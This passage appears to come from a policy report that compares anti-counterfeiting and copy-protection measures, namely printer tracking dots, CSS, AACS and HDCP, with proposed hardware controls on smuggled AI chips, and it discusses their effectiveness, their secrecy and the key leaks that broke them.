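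The U.S. Treasury had estimated that about one note in 10,000 worldwide was counterfeit in 2005, and it thought the rate was roughly the same inside and outside the United States. The rate has fallen since then, but probably by less than the difference between the two estimates. As Judson acknowledges, part of that difference comes from better information about how quickly people detect counterfeits, which would have lowered the estimate even if counterfeiting had not changed.

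The value of counterfeits passed in the United States rose from $39.7 million in fiscal 2000 to $102 million in fiscal 2023, before adjusting for inflation. But currency in circulation grew faster, from about $540 billion in 2001 to $2.3 trillion in 2023. If half of all dollars are abroad, as Judson assumes for this comparison, passed counterfeits fell from roughly $175 to $90 for every million dollars in domestic circulation. This probably overstates the improvement for cashiers, because many of the additional notes are $100 bills, which people often keep as savings. Saved notes add to the currency total without adding to the payments in which a cashier could be given a counterfeit.

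Amateur counterfeits have not disappeared. Nearly 90% of fakes of $20 and below are of low quality, which in Judson's classification typically means they came from an ink-jet printer or a copier. Most make little or no attempt to imitate the security features, and a cashier with minimal training could spot them. High-quality counterfeits of these denominations amounted to less than $2 million in 2023. Blocking was best suited to preventing amateur counterfeiting and may have reduced it, but people were still printing and spending crude $20 notes two decades after the central banks' system went into image software.

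### Separating blocking from other causes

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of blocking on the amount of counterfeiting. Judson attributes the decline at least partly to more secure notes and better public education, and does not mention blocking in copiers or software. The two government fact sheets give much the same reasons and add law enforcement.

These causes are hard to separate because they arrived together. The redesigned notes of 1996 had a watermark visible against the light, a plastic security thread and ink that changes colour when the note is tilted. The $20 note of 2003 kept all three, made the colour change more dramatic, and added background colours and the circles. The government advertised the new features widely. If people passed fewer fake $20 notes afterwards, the copier check might have stopped some counterfeiters, or cashiers might have become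 better at recognising fakes.

The $100 note provides a partial test, because it did not carry the circles until the 2009 series. According to Judson, the Federal Reserve found about 57 counterfeits per million $100 notes in fiscal 1996 and about 17 in fiscal 2008. The circles cannot explain this fall, but the 1996 redesign might, and so might police work against the professionals who make most fake $100 notes. Blocking may still have worked for smaller notes, which amateurs prefer. But since counterfeiting of the $100 note fell by more than two-thirds without the circles, a similar fall after their introduction would not be enough to prove that they worked.

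Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. The National Research Council quoted estimates of 5 counterfeits per million notes for the dollar, 65 for the euro and 160 for the pound. The dollar had the lowest rate even though it was the last of the three to adopt the circles. But the currencies differ in many other ways, and the council's committee attributed the dollar's low rate largely to the Secret Service.

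The committee's 2007 report explains why better accounting would not completely solve the problem. It models counterfeiting as a flow of notes from production to a stockpile, then to a first attempt to spend them, and finally into circulation. Police, cashiers and banks remove notes along the way. The model also includes the notes that blocking prevents, but because those notes never exist, the National Research Council calls their repository "virtual". Researchers would have to infer how many notes were prevented from changes in the rate of production, which they cannot observe directly either.

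The model is still useful for comparing blocking with other defences. The committee imagined two security features. One deters 10% of attempts to make a counterfeit and 90% of attempts to spend one, and the other does the reverse. With the committee's assumed numbers, the first leaves a third as much counterfeit money in circulation as the second. This is because a control on production works once, when somebody tries to make the note, while a feature that cashiers can check works every time the note changes hands. The committee warned against using such a simple model to set policy. But it gives a reason to expect more from a good watermark than from an equally reliable block in a copier, and it is consistent with the credit that officials give to the notes themselves.

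A convincing study would compare notes or machines that differed only in whether blocking applied to them. Researchers could have compared two otherwise identical notes, one with the circles and one without, or tracked counterfeits from printers sold before and after the manufacturer added the check. The programme's secrecy made this difficult. Currency News reports the launch of a database of counterfeiting statistics from 60 countries, which could at least let researchers compare currencies that adopted the pattern at different times.

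Governments that introduce controls on AI chips could avoid some of this uncertainty by estimating the rate of smuggling before a control takes effect, publishing the date on which each chip model receives it, and introducing it on some models before others. Smugglers might still switch to the uncontrolled models, just as counterfeiters may have switched from copiers to ink-jet printers. A fall in smuggling of the controlled chips would then overstate the benefit, and governments would need the total for all chips to tell whether smuggling had fallen or had shifted to other models.

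## Tracking dots printed by colour laser printers

Many colour laser printers and copiers add yellow tracking dots to every page. The dots identify the machine that printed the page and, on some models, the date and time of printing. Unlike a banknote check, they don't stop a forger from making a copy, but they help the police trace it afterwards. Most buyers did not know about the dots until journalists reported them in 2004, about twenty years after Xerox says it developed the first version.

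### What the dots encode

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, worked out how one of these patterns stores information and published its findings in October 2005. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* covers Xerox's DocuColor machines, which print a grid with 15 columns and 8 rows of possible dot positions. The printer repeats this grid, which measures about half an inch by one inch, over the whole page, so even a small piece of paper can carry a complete copy.

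A dot stands for 1 and a gap for 0. Each column except the leftmost is a binary number. Below the top row, which is not part of the number, the rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom. An investigator reads a column by adding up the values of the rows that have dots. The serial number occupies three or four columns, with two decimal digits in each. In EFF's example, the serial number 00654321 is split into 00, 65, 43 and 21, and the column for 65 has dots in the rows worth 64 and 1. Other columns give the date and time, and about four of the fourteen were usually unused.

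The top row and the leftmost column help catch reading errors. The printer adds a dot at the top of a column when needed to make the column's total odd. The column for 65 needs two dots, so it gets a third at the top, while the column for 21 already has three and needs no extra dot. The leftmost column does the same for the rows below the top one. If a crease hides one dot, one row and one column will each have an even number of dots, and the missing dot is where they cross.

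Xerox did not encrypt the data in the dots, so anyone who knows the layout can read it. The dots are less than a millimetre across and hard to see in ordinary light because they are yellow on white. Under blue light they look black, and most people can see them with a magnifying glass. Other manufacturers use different patterns. EFF also found dots on pages from Canon machines, but those dots did not fit into a rectangle, and EFF's 2005 guide does not explain them.

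### From a page to a buyer

A serial number helps the police only if somebody knows who bought the printer. *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (Tuohey, 2004), a PC World article, describes how the US Secret Service traces buyers, based on an account from Lorelei Pagano, one of its counterfeiting specialists. When the Secret Service receives a suspected forgery, its staff identify the printer's brand and serial number and contact the manufacturer. Some manufacturers, including Xerox, keep a customer database and share the buyer's details with the government. If the manufacturer sold the printer through a distributor, investigators may have to ask the distributor instead.

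Sales records are often the weak point in tracing a printer to its buyer. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008), a newspaper column, describes a visit by two Dutch police officers to a distributor during an investigation into forged railway tickets. The officers knew the exact model and hoped to learn who had bought the printer. The distributor's records showed only which batch it had arrived in, so the officers left with sales information on about 100 printers. This narrowed the search but still left many customers to investigate.

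Even perfect records identify only the printer's buyer, who may not be the person who printed the page. EFF collected some of its first samples from DocuColor machines in San Francisco copy shops, where anyone could walk in and print. The dots on those pages would lead the police to the shop. The time of printing might matter more than the serial number, since the shop could compare that time with its receipts.

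### How manufacturers came to add the dots

Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, told Tuohey that the company had developed its first encoding mechanism in house about 20 years earlier, because several countries were worried about allowing it to sell colour machines there. Other companies followed. If Crean is right, the dots began as a way to get a product into foreign markets. FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy*, a legal commentary, instead attributes the programme to the Secret Service. The two accounts may describe different stages, since Crean also said that the American government had been "on board all along" and had sent people to Xerox's laboratories.

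The best evidence for the 1990s comes from papers that the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released to EFF in December 2008. EFF had asked ten federal agencies for documents under freedom-of-information law. The papers include a July 1995 letter from A. Armand of the Banque de France to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. Armand chaired the steering committee of Special Study Group 2, the central banks' committee on copier counterfeiting.

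Armand reported on three technologies. Two would let copiers recognise banknotes, but neither was ready. One used a printed mark, which Omron had developed, and the other used special fibres in the paper, which the copier would detect with microwaves. The third was a tracing system that let police determine which machine had made a counterfeit. The Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members then made all the world's colour copiers, had developed it "voluntarily", and it was already in operation.

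Tracing probably came first because it needed the least cooperation. Manufacturers could add dots to a page without waiting for central banks to change their banknotes, which had to happen before a copier could detect a mark or a fibre. The JBMA was also resisting the fibre system because its members had no experience with microwaves in copiers.

It is debatable how voluntary this was. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, argues that manufacturers feared regulation, or even a ban, if their machines became known as counterfeiting tools. Armand's letter offers some support for this. The steering committee thought governments might eventually need to block imports of copiers and scanners without adequate anti-counterfeiting systems, and it set up an expert group to examine the legal issues. But the tracing system had been running for about two years by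 then, so this threat cannot explain why the industry built it. Some countries' earlier reluctance to admit Xerox's machines is a better explanation.

The arrangement was cheap to run. In September 1997 Robert Stone of the Bureau of Engraving and Printing wrote to the Secret Service that the JBMA had been paying for the decoding software alone but now wanted users to contribute. Each country would pay 500,000 yen, about $4,000 at the time, and 200,000 yen for each later upgrade. In a draft budget, the JBMA estimated that maintaining and distributing the software would cost 29 million yen, or roughly $240,000, over six years. It expected 22 countries to take part at first and 30 eventually. These figures exclude the cost of making printers add the dots, which was presumably also small per machine.

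The JBMA also drafted rules for distributing the decoding software, known as BITMAP. Only a country's central bank or national police headquarters could ask for it. The JBMA would check each request with the study group's secretary or the country's embassy in Japan, record every floppy disk in a register, and deal with a single custodian. The custodian had to promise to keep the software away from criminals and its details confidential. The draft described the software's purpose as identifying the copier behind a counterfeit, but the custodian did not have to promise to use it only on counterfeits, so each country could in effect decide which pages to examine.

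A *Distribution list of the Tracing System* lists eleven countries that received the software between May and September 1998. Most recipients were central banks, including those of Germany, Switzerland, Mexico and Latvia. In Morocco the software went to the Royal Gendarmerie, and in South Korea it went to the national police.

### Gaps in the documents

None of the released papers is a signed agreement on tracing. *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* (Stone, 1998) mentions a memorandum of understanding signed by the study group and the JBMA, but that memorandum covered banknote detectors. The papers show an industry association supplying a tracing service, central banks and police forces using it, and individual manufacturers answering inquiries without charge. They don't show what any company had promised to do, or what would have happened to a company that stopped cooperating.

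It is also unclear which system the papers describe. In his 1997 letter, Stone reported on the upgrade to the "Bitmap tracing system" and said that nothing had changed in the "Add-Dot tracing system". *Tracking dots in printers* treats BITMAP as the yellow-dot system. That may be right, but Stone seems to have thought of Bitmap and Add-Dot as two separate systems, and he explained neither.

The release is also a small and uneven sample. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* has 25 entries. Many are emails and press statements from 2004 about the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which, according to Foster, does not track users.

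Later writers have sometimes claimed more than this evidence supports. *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019), a survey of research on detecting forgeries, asserts that all major manufacturers of colour laser printers have entered a secret agreement with governments. EFF was more careful in a 2015 note on its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, writing that some documents suggested such an agreement, but "we still don't know if this is correct".

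The evidence is better for a narrower arrangement in the United States. According to EFF's October 2005 press release, *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the Secret Service admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers. In 2012 the agency named companies that cooperated with it in reply to another freedom-of-information request, according to *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, Dave_Minsky's summary of the reply on the technology news site Slashdot. A list of names would confirm that companies cooperated, but not on what terms.

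### The disclosures of 2004 and 2005

Manufacturers had no legal duty to tell customers about the dots, and few did. Xerox did so at least once, in a German product sheet for the DocuColor 5252 that EFF (2005) quoted in its July 2005 request to the Secret Service. The sheet stated that the machine put a normally invisible code on every copy so that the printing system could be identified if necessary. In EFF's translation, the machine complies with the "standards" of numerous governments, but the German word, *Forderung*, means a demand. A German customer who read the sheet closely could therefore have learned that the code existed and that governments had asked for it.

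Most people first heard of the dots in the autumn of 2004. In Germany, campaigners gave Canon a Big Brother Award, a mock prize for invading privacy, for secretly adding a unique code to every printout. Dutch police then confirmed to the online magazine Webwereld that they used such codes successfully. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004) reported that members of the Dutch parliament asked the economics minister to name the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy. According to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005), the minister agreed that manufacturers should inform their customers but did not require them to.

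Tuohey told American readers about the dots in a November 2004 article. Crean described the dots openly, comparing them to a licence plate, and said they covered less than a thousandth of the page. Tuohey warned that anyone who tried to disable the mechanism would probably just break the printer.

EFF's researchers had printed test sheets in copy shops and copied out the dots, but could not interpret them without knowing the machines' serial numbers. EFF then asked the public for samples, and supporters sent in pages from many printers. Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, told a reporter that the team decoded the dots about a week after the printouts arrived. Cheung, in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*, reports that the total cost was less than $1,000 and that the team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope.

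For years, central banks and manufacturers had restricted the decoding software to approved officials, but a few volunteers reproduced part of what it did at almost no cost. DocuColor printers still marked every page after October 2005, and the police could still ask Xerox who had bought a particular machine. But employers, foreign governments and curious strangers could now read the serial number and time of printing too.

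### Anonymous speech and other uses

EFF's main worry was that governments would use the dots to identify people who print political material. American law gives anonymous pamphlets strong protection, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. That protection is weaker if the printer adds its serial number to the page. Lee Tien, an EFF attorney quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Secret tracking codes in laser printers cracked*, pointed to the underground pamphlets of the Soviet Union, whose authors depended on paper being anonymous. A protest campaign called Seeing Yellow made a similar case, calling the dots a "direct attack on the privacy" of printer owners and users, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers.

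Pagano told Tuohey that the Secret Service extracted information only in connection with a criminal act. Crean told EFF that Xerox considered each request separately and identified machines only when the document was suspected currency, never a pamphlet or letter. John Morris, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, would not be reassured "unless there's some type of statute". His objection is a good one even if Pagano and Crean were truthful, because either organisation could change its policy without telling anyone.

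European police used the dots to investigate more than forged banknotes, and the railway tickets were one example. Europol, the EU's police agency, was collecting information on traceable copiers by 2000, and in 2003 EU governments agreed to fund a BITMAP intelligence centre there. Its database would hold decoded information and personal data on companies and people connected with investigations. By 2007, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros.

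That history treats the change as typical of how surveillance expands inside institutions. The figures do show that a tool for protecting banknotes was soon used more often for another purpose, apparently without a public decision. However, "documents" is a broad word. If most of the requests concerned forged passports and tickets, the police had moved from one kind of forgery to another, which many people would accept. Tracing the author of a leaflet would be a much bigger step, and there seems to be no publicly documented case of it.

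Still, the technical means have spread to countries where that step is easier to imagine. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that Ukraine and Turkey were among the most frequent users of Europol's help, and that Europol instructors supported BITMAP training for Russian police.

Satu Hassi, a Finnish Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether the dots complied with EU law. Frattini (2008), the commissioner for justice, replied in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* that the Commission knew of no specific national or EU law on tracking mechanisms in printers and copiers. He thought the information in the dots did not necessarily count as personal data. But to the extent that it allowed someone to identify an individual, processing it might violate the rights to privacy and to protection of personal data. He added that the EU's 1995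 data protection directive applied whatever the technology.

Frattini did not find that any manufacturer or police force had broken the law, and he announced no investigation, so his answer was weaker than some reports suggested. Pinsent Masons, for example, told readers there was a danger that the printers were breaking European laws. Frattini's condition matters because a serial number identifies only a machine until somebody combines it with a sales record to identify a person, which is what the police want it for.

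EFF welcomed the reply but wrongly treated the dots as an American policy, asking whether the US government was sharing its knowledge with European governments. The documents EFF received that December showed that the JBMA had been sending its software directly to European central banks for years, and that a French official had chaired the committee that oversaw the work.

### What the police gained

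Those who used the tracing system called it effective but gave few details. Armand told Greenspan that it considerably increased the likelihood of catching counterfeiters. In 1998 Stone called it a success with police forces "in solving crimes or convicting counterfeiters", without naming a case. A Dutch police spokesman mentioned successes but declined to describe them. The railway-ticket investigation is the best-documented use, but the published accounts do not say whether it led to a conviction.

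Without named prosecutions, outsiders have only the word of those who did the tracing for how often it worked. The dots could still have been useful. Police had good reason to keep a secret method quiet, and a lead that takes them to a suspect's door may never come up in court if they find counterfeit notes inside. To prove which printer had produced the notes, they would want the printer itself anyway.

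Ink-jet printers are the main limit on what tracking dots could achieve. As far as EFF knows, only colour laser printers and similar machines deliberately encode their serial numbers. *Privacy worries?*, a 2005 newspaper column, quoted Secret Service spokesman Eric Zahren, who defended the dots by pointing to the growing share of counterfeits that came from copiers and printers. But ink-jets accounted for nearly all of that share, so the dots could help with only a small part of the problem he described.

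The small share for lasers is only weak evidence that forgers avoided machines that could identify them. For most of the period, forgers had no more reason than anyone else to know about the dots, and a tracing control cannot deter people who don't know about it, even if it helps catch them. Ink-jets were also cheaper, which is enough to explain why amateurs preferred them.

### The Reality Winner case

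The best-known story about tracking dots concerns a leak, not counterfeiting. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor working for the US National Security Agency, printed a classified report on Russian attempts to interfere with the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website. The Intercept published a scan on 5 June. Security researchers soon decoded yellow dots on the scan, which gave a printer serial number and a date, 9 May 2017. Many people concluded that the dots had led investigators to Winner.

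The court papers describe a different route to Winner's arrest. Before publishing the report, The Intercept showed the government a copy to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, the agency noticed that the pages appeared creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of a secure building. It audited its own records and found that six people had printed the report. One of them, Winner, had exchanged emails with the news outlet from her work computer. FBI agents questioned her on 3 June, and she admitted taking the document. Sophos, a security company that covered the case in 2018, also attributed her arrest to the internal audit. She pleaded guilty in June 2018 and was sentenced to five years and three months.

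Winner was therefore under arrest two days before the public could see the dots. Investigators could have read them earlier on the copy from The Intercept, and may have done so to confirm what the audit showed, but they did not need to. An office that logs every print job already knows who printed a document and when, while the dots would have identified only a shared printer and a time. They would be much more useful on a page from a printer that kept no such logs.

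The case does show that a publisher can reveal tracking information by accident. The Intercept published the printer's serial number and the printing date when it posted a scan, apparently without realising they were there.

### How many printers leave marks

By the mid-2000s, nearly all the Canon, Dell, Epson and Kyocera models on EFF's list of printers, which it no longer updates, printed tracking dots. Cheung reported finding them even on pages from a $299 printer. EFF saw no dots on pages from the 18 models it listed from two other manufacturers, but it warned that this proved little, because a printer could mark its pages in a way the researchers did not know how to detect.

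In a larger study, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018), Richter, Escher and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. They found four pattern formats, including some that nobody had previously described, and wrote software that could detect the patterns automatically and decode most of them. They also released a tool for anonymising printed pages.

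TU Dresden's 2018 announcement, *Yellow dots identify printers*, says that printers add the dots to "almost all color prints". *A code of 0.025 mm created to catch banknote counterfeiters*, a later article on the Catalan website apd.cat, puts the number of models with patterns at more than a hundred. Neither figure is a measured share of the printers in use. The sample of pages was not random, and part of it was already old because some pages came from a German research centre that had studied the same marks in 2005.

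By 2017, EFF had taken a stronger view. It warned that all recent colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, though not necessarily in yellow dots, including the models on its list without visible dots. It offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that wanted to deny this, but the list contains none.

### Why the dots lasted

Tracking dots have outlasted many controls that took more engineering, mainly because they caused users no visible inconvenience. Photoshop's customers discovered its banknote check within months because the program would not open their pictures. A printer that adds tracking dots still prints every page at normal speed, and the pages look normal, so most owners had no occasion to discover the dots. Once they knew, they had little practical reason to replace a working printer.

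This also explains why most of the complaints have been about secrecy. Morris wanted at least a notice to consumers, EFF wanted manufacturers to tell buyers at the point of sale, and Dutch politicians wanted a list of companies. Manufacturers could have met all three demands and kept the dots. Because they had said almost nothing, critics had to work out what the dots contained and could not check official assurances about how the dots were used. The apd.cat article still presents the dots as an anti-counterfeiting measure that now lets authorities track whistleblowers.

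Secrecy did help the police somewhat, since a forger who doesn't know about a mark won't try to avoid it. The trackers that American officials have reportedly hidden in some shipments of AI chips also rely on secrecy. A location check built into the chip itself could not stay secret for long, because buyers spending millions of dollars on hardware will find out what it does.

A forger can't profit from a counterfeit note without handing over evidence, because the tracking dots are printed on it. A smuggled chip, however, stays in its new owner's building, and any report of its location has to leave through a network that the owner controls. A regulator would therefore have to decide in advance what to do about a chip that stops reporting.

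## Copy protection in DVD and Blu-ray players

Film studios have used copy protection on digital discs since they began selling DVDs in 1997. This protection is a form of digital rights management (DRM), which means technical limits on how buyers may use or copy digital content. It relies on encryption, which scrambles the film so that only a device with the right cryptographic key can play it. Many DVD owners have wanted to copy films or play them on equipment the studios had not approved, whereas few owners of colour copiers want to copy banknotes.

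Encryption normally lets two people who trust each other keep their messages secret from outsiders. With DRM, the customer who is meant to watch the film is also the person who might copy it. That customer owns both the disc with the scrambled film and the player that unscrambles it. The customer also has the key, because the player needs it for every film it shows, though the manufacturer can hide it inside the player.

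### How DVD players got their keys

The studios were reluctant to release films digitally without a safeguard, because a customer could make a near-perfect copy and send it round the world. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) describes how electronics and computer companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for them in mid-1996. Each maker of DVD players paid an administrative fee and received a set of "player keys" and the details of the scrambling method. The maker had to keep the keys confidential and prevent its players from passing protected data to an internal recording device, such as a computer's hard drive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a licensed device could decrypt and play a film but not copy it.

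The keys gave the studios power over more than copying. A player without them could not play the studios' films, so manufacturers had to accept the licence's other terms. One of these required region coding, which means that a player sold in one part of the world will not play discs sold in another. This let a studio release a film on disc in America while European cinemas were still showing it, and charge different prices in different countries. Region coding does not prevent copying, and it mostly inconvenienced people who had bought a genuine disc abroad.

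Manufacturers accepted these terms because a licensed player could play the studios' films in addition to everything an unlicensed player could. They also had a say in the rules, since the DVD Copy Control Association, which took over the licensing, reserved three of its twelve board seats for electronics manufacturers and three for computer manufacturers, along with five for film companies. The studios could not offer a similar bargain for broadcast television, because stations sent it out unencrypted, so they sought a legal mandate called the broadcast flag.

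### The break of 1999 and the lawsuit

CSS was broken in less than three years. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online obtained the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then published DeCSS, a program that removed the protection from a disc. Judging by the trial record, he wanted to watch DVDs on the Linux operating system, which did not yet have a licensed player. By the end of the year the program was on hundreds of websites.

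One of the websites that posted the program belonged to Eric Corley, who published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine about weaknesses in computer security. Eight studios sued Corley and others in January 2000, and within days Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the defendants to take the program down. They complied but kept linking to other sites that had it, which they called "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial, Kaplan barred them from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the order in November 2001.

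Two of the rulings would matter for other built-in controls. The defence argued that CSS could not count as an effective measure, since Johansen had broken it easily. Kaplan rejected this, so a control can keep its legal protection even after someone has broken it. The defence also argued that a computer program is speech, which the US Constitution protects. The courts agreed, but held that Congress could still restrict a program because of what it does when someone runs it.

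Kaplan knew that DeCSS was already widely available and that his order could not recall it, but he hoped to deter others. The studios had no easy technical remedy either, because discs with new encryption would not have worked in the players customers already owned.

### Section 1201

The studios sued under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. Section 1201 bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, making or supplying tools designed mainly for such circumvention, and supplying tools that defeat measures against copying. Corley had broken the second ban.

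Congress wrote exceptions into the law for libraries deciding whether to buy a work, for programmers who need one program to work with another, and for encryption research and security testing, among others. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt people whose lawful uses of works the law would otherwise hinder. But the Librarian's exemptions apply only to the ban on circumventing controls, so someone may be allowed to circumvent a control even though nobody is allowed to supply the necessary tool. American copyright law allows "fair use" of a work without permission, for example in criticism or teaching, but the appeals court held that intending to make fair use of a film does not excuse breaking its encryption.

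Section 1201 affects repairers because so many machines now contain copyrighted software. Lexmark invoked it against a company whose chips let other firms refill Lexmark's printer cartridges, and Chamberlain invoked it against a maker of replacement garage door remotes. Both lost on appeal in 2004. The Chamberlain court required a link between the circumvention and some infringement of copyright (Mulligan and Perzanowski 2007, *The Magnificence of the Disaster*). Not every court has done so since. The Librarian has exempted many kinds of repair, including work on cars and phones, but repairers may still have to make their own tools. Firmware on an AI chip is also copyrighted, so an outside engineer who wanted to repair a chip or test its built-in control might face the same uncertainty.

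### Sony BMG's compact discs

The worst public scandal over DRM involved music CDs. The music on a CD has to be unencrypted for ordinary CD players to read it, so computers can read it too. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, responded by adding software to its discs that started automatically when a customer put one into a Windows computer and interfered with attempts to copy the music. The company used two such programs, XCP and MediaMax, from rival suppliers. It made more than 12.6 million discs with one or the other between January and November 2005, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*.

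On 31 October 2005 Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, reported that an XCP disc had put a rootkit on his computer. A rootkit is software that hides files and programs from a computer's owner, and intruders typically use one to avoid detection. F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, had warned Sony BMG about XCP's rootkit four weeks earlier. Thomas Hesse, a Sony BMG executive, said on the radio that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is", and asked why they should care. Within days, attackers were distributing malware designed to hide itself using XCP's rootkit. Mulligan and Perzanowski report that more than half a million networks contained at least one computer with XCP on it.

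Researchers then found that both programs contacted a company server whenever someone played a protected disc, revealing which disc it was and the computer's internet address. Sony BMG had stated in its licence terms that the software collected no information about users. MediaMax installed itself even if the customer refused the terms. The tools the company released to remove the two programs opened new security holes.

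Felten and Halderman (2006), in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*, doubt that this was bad luck, since two competing suppliers had made strikingly similar choices. A designer of copy-protection software has to get it onto a computer whose owner gains nothing from it, and then keep the owner from removing it. Spyware designers face the same two problems, so it isn't surprising that both groups mislead the owner about the installation, hide the program and provide no proper way to uninstall it. The argument applies most strongly to software that a seller adds to a machine someone already owns. A chipmaker can install a control before the sale and describe it in the contract, so it has less need to conceal the control. But any added code that runs with high privileges can contain mistakes that an attacker could use.

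Sony BMG spent roughly $6.5 million recalling 4.7 million XCP discs, of which customers had already bought about 2.1 million. It also settled a series of lawsuits and government cases. In January 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced its own settlement in *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks, Limited CD Use*. "Consumers' computers belong to them," said the agency's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras. The settlement required Sony BMG to pay customers up to $150 each for damage done to their computers when they tried to remove the software, and to obtain consent before installing such software again.

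The backlash depended on buyers knowing what was on the disc. An XCP album by the band Van Zant fell from 887th to 1,392nd in Amazon's music rankings in a day, after customers posted warnings in their reviews. Its sales hardly changed in physical shops, where buyers saw no such warnings.

Felten and Halderman had been studying the discs before Russinovich published, but section 1201 slowed them down. Both had faced legal threats over earlier research, Halderman from the supplier of MediaMax, and they spent part of their time discussing liability with lawyers. Mulligan and Perzanowski, who were among those lawyers and so are not neutral, write that the delay left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary. The researchers might well have won in court, since the US Department of Justice had argued in 2001 that the DMCA "simply does not apply" to scientists studying access controls.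 But a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner, and the threat alone can delay a warning.

### Replaceable keys and the revolt of 2007

The next generation of discs, Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD, used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which was designed to cope with leaked keys. Its licensing body included IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Sony, Disney and Warner Brothers, according to CTV News. Each disc carries a block of data that an approved player combines with its own keys to unlock the film. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body revokes them by changing that block on future discs so that the keys no longer unlock them.

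The system got its first serious test within a year of the first players going on sale. Dark Reading's *Effort to take down hack postings results in crippling rebellion* dates the discovery of an AACS key that could unlock most of the discs then in existence to February 2007. In April the licensing body's lawyers began sending letters demanding the key's removal from websites. One recipient was Digg, a popular site where users voted on links to news stories.

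Digg took the links down, and on 1 May its users responded by posting the key faster than the staff could delete it. For a time every story on the front page linked to it. That night Digg gave in, and its founder, Kevin Rose, published the key himself. *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggests that Digg was thinking more of its market share than of principle. The letters had made the key far better known. In practice, the key threatened the studios less than the publicity implied, because using it took technical skill and special software, as The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) pointed out.

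Revocation was already under way by then. The first attacks had exploited weaknesses in WinDVD and PowerDVD, two programs for playing discs on a computer. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that their makers had released corrected versions and that new discs would disable the old versions. Revocation could not protect films that were already on sale, and unlocked copies of those were online.

Everyone with an old version of WinDVD or PowerDVD, including people who had never copied a disc, had to install an update before they could watch a new film. This was easy on a connected computer, but people whose player had no internet connection, or whose manufacturer had stopped issuing updates, might have to replace the machine. Honest owners are affected because many players share a key, and a licensing body cannot revoke it for one dishonest owner without revoking it for the others. Giving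 each unit its own key avoids most of this harm. Separate keys would matter even more for AI chips, since revoking a whole chip model could shut down hospitals' and universities' computers along with a smuggler's.

Revocation also relied on customers buying new discs, because the discs carried the revocation data to the player. An AI chip needs nothing comparable to keep calculating, so a maker could revoke a smuggled chip only if the chip had to obtain something regularly, such as a fresh licence or signed firmware.

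### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the picture on the cable between a disc player and a television and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that every device has its own private key and a matching public key. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key. If both private keys are genuine, the devices arrive at the same secret number, which they use to encrypt the picture. A genuine private key can come only from a single master key, which the licensing authority keeps.

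On 14 September 2010 news spread that someone had posted the master key online. Intel confirmed two days later that the key was real, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Anyone could now create keys that licensed devices would accept. This made revocation useless, since an unlicensed manufacturer could produce unlimited new keys. Researchers had warned in 2001 of a total defeat of this kind.

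Unlike the break of CSS, the leak did not immediately give ordinary people a way to copy films. A report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) said that using the key would require custom hardware, so the studios had more to fear from black-market manufacturers than from someone with a free program. According to TechSpot, Intel said that several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP and that it could sue makers of circumvention devices under the DMCA. Princeton CITP also expected little to change, because HDCP had been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

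HDCP shows that giving every device its own key isn't enough if all the keys depend on one secret. AI chips could avoid this weakness if each chip generated its own private key and nobody else held a copy. But the manufacturer would still need its own key to sign firmware or licences, and a leak of that key could affect every chip that accepted its signatures.

### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued that DRM could not keep popular films and music out of circulation, however good its design. They presented the argument at a workshop on DRM, according to *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, an item on the technology news site LWN. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean every way of sharing copied material, from swapping discs by hand to file-sharing networks. (The word now usually refers to hidden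 parts of the internet.)

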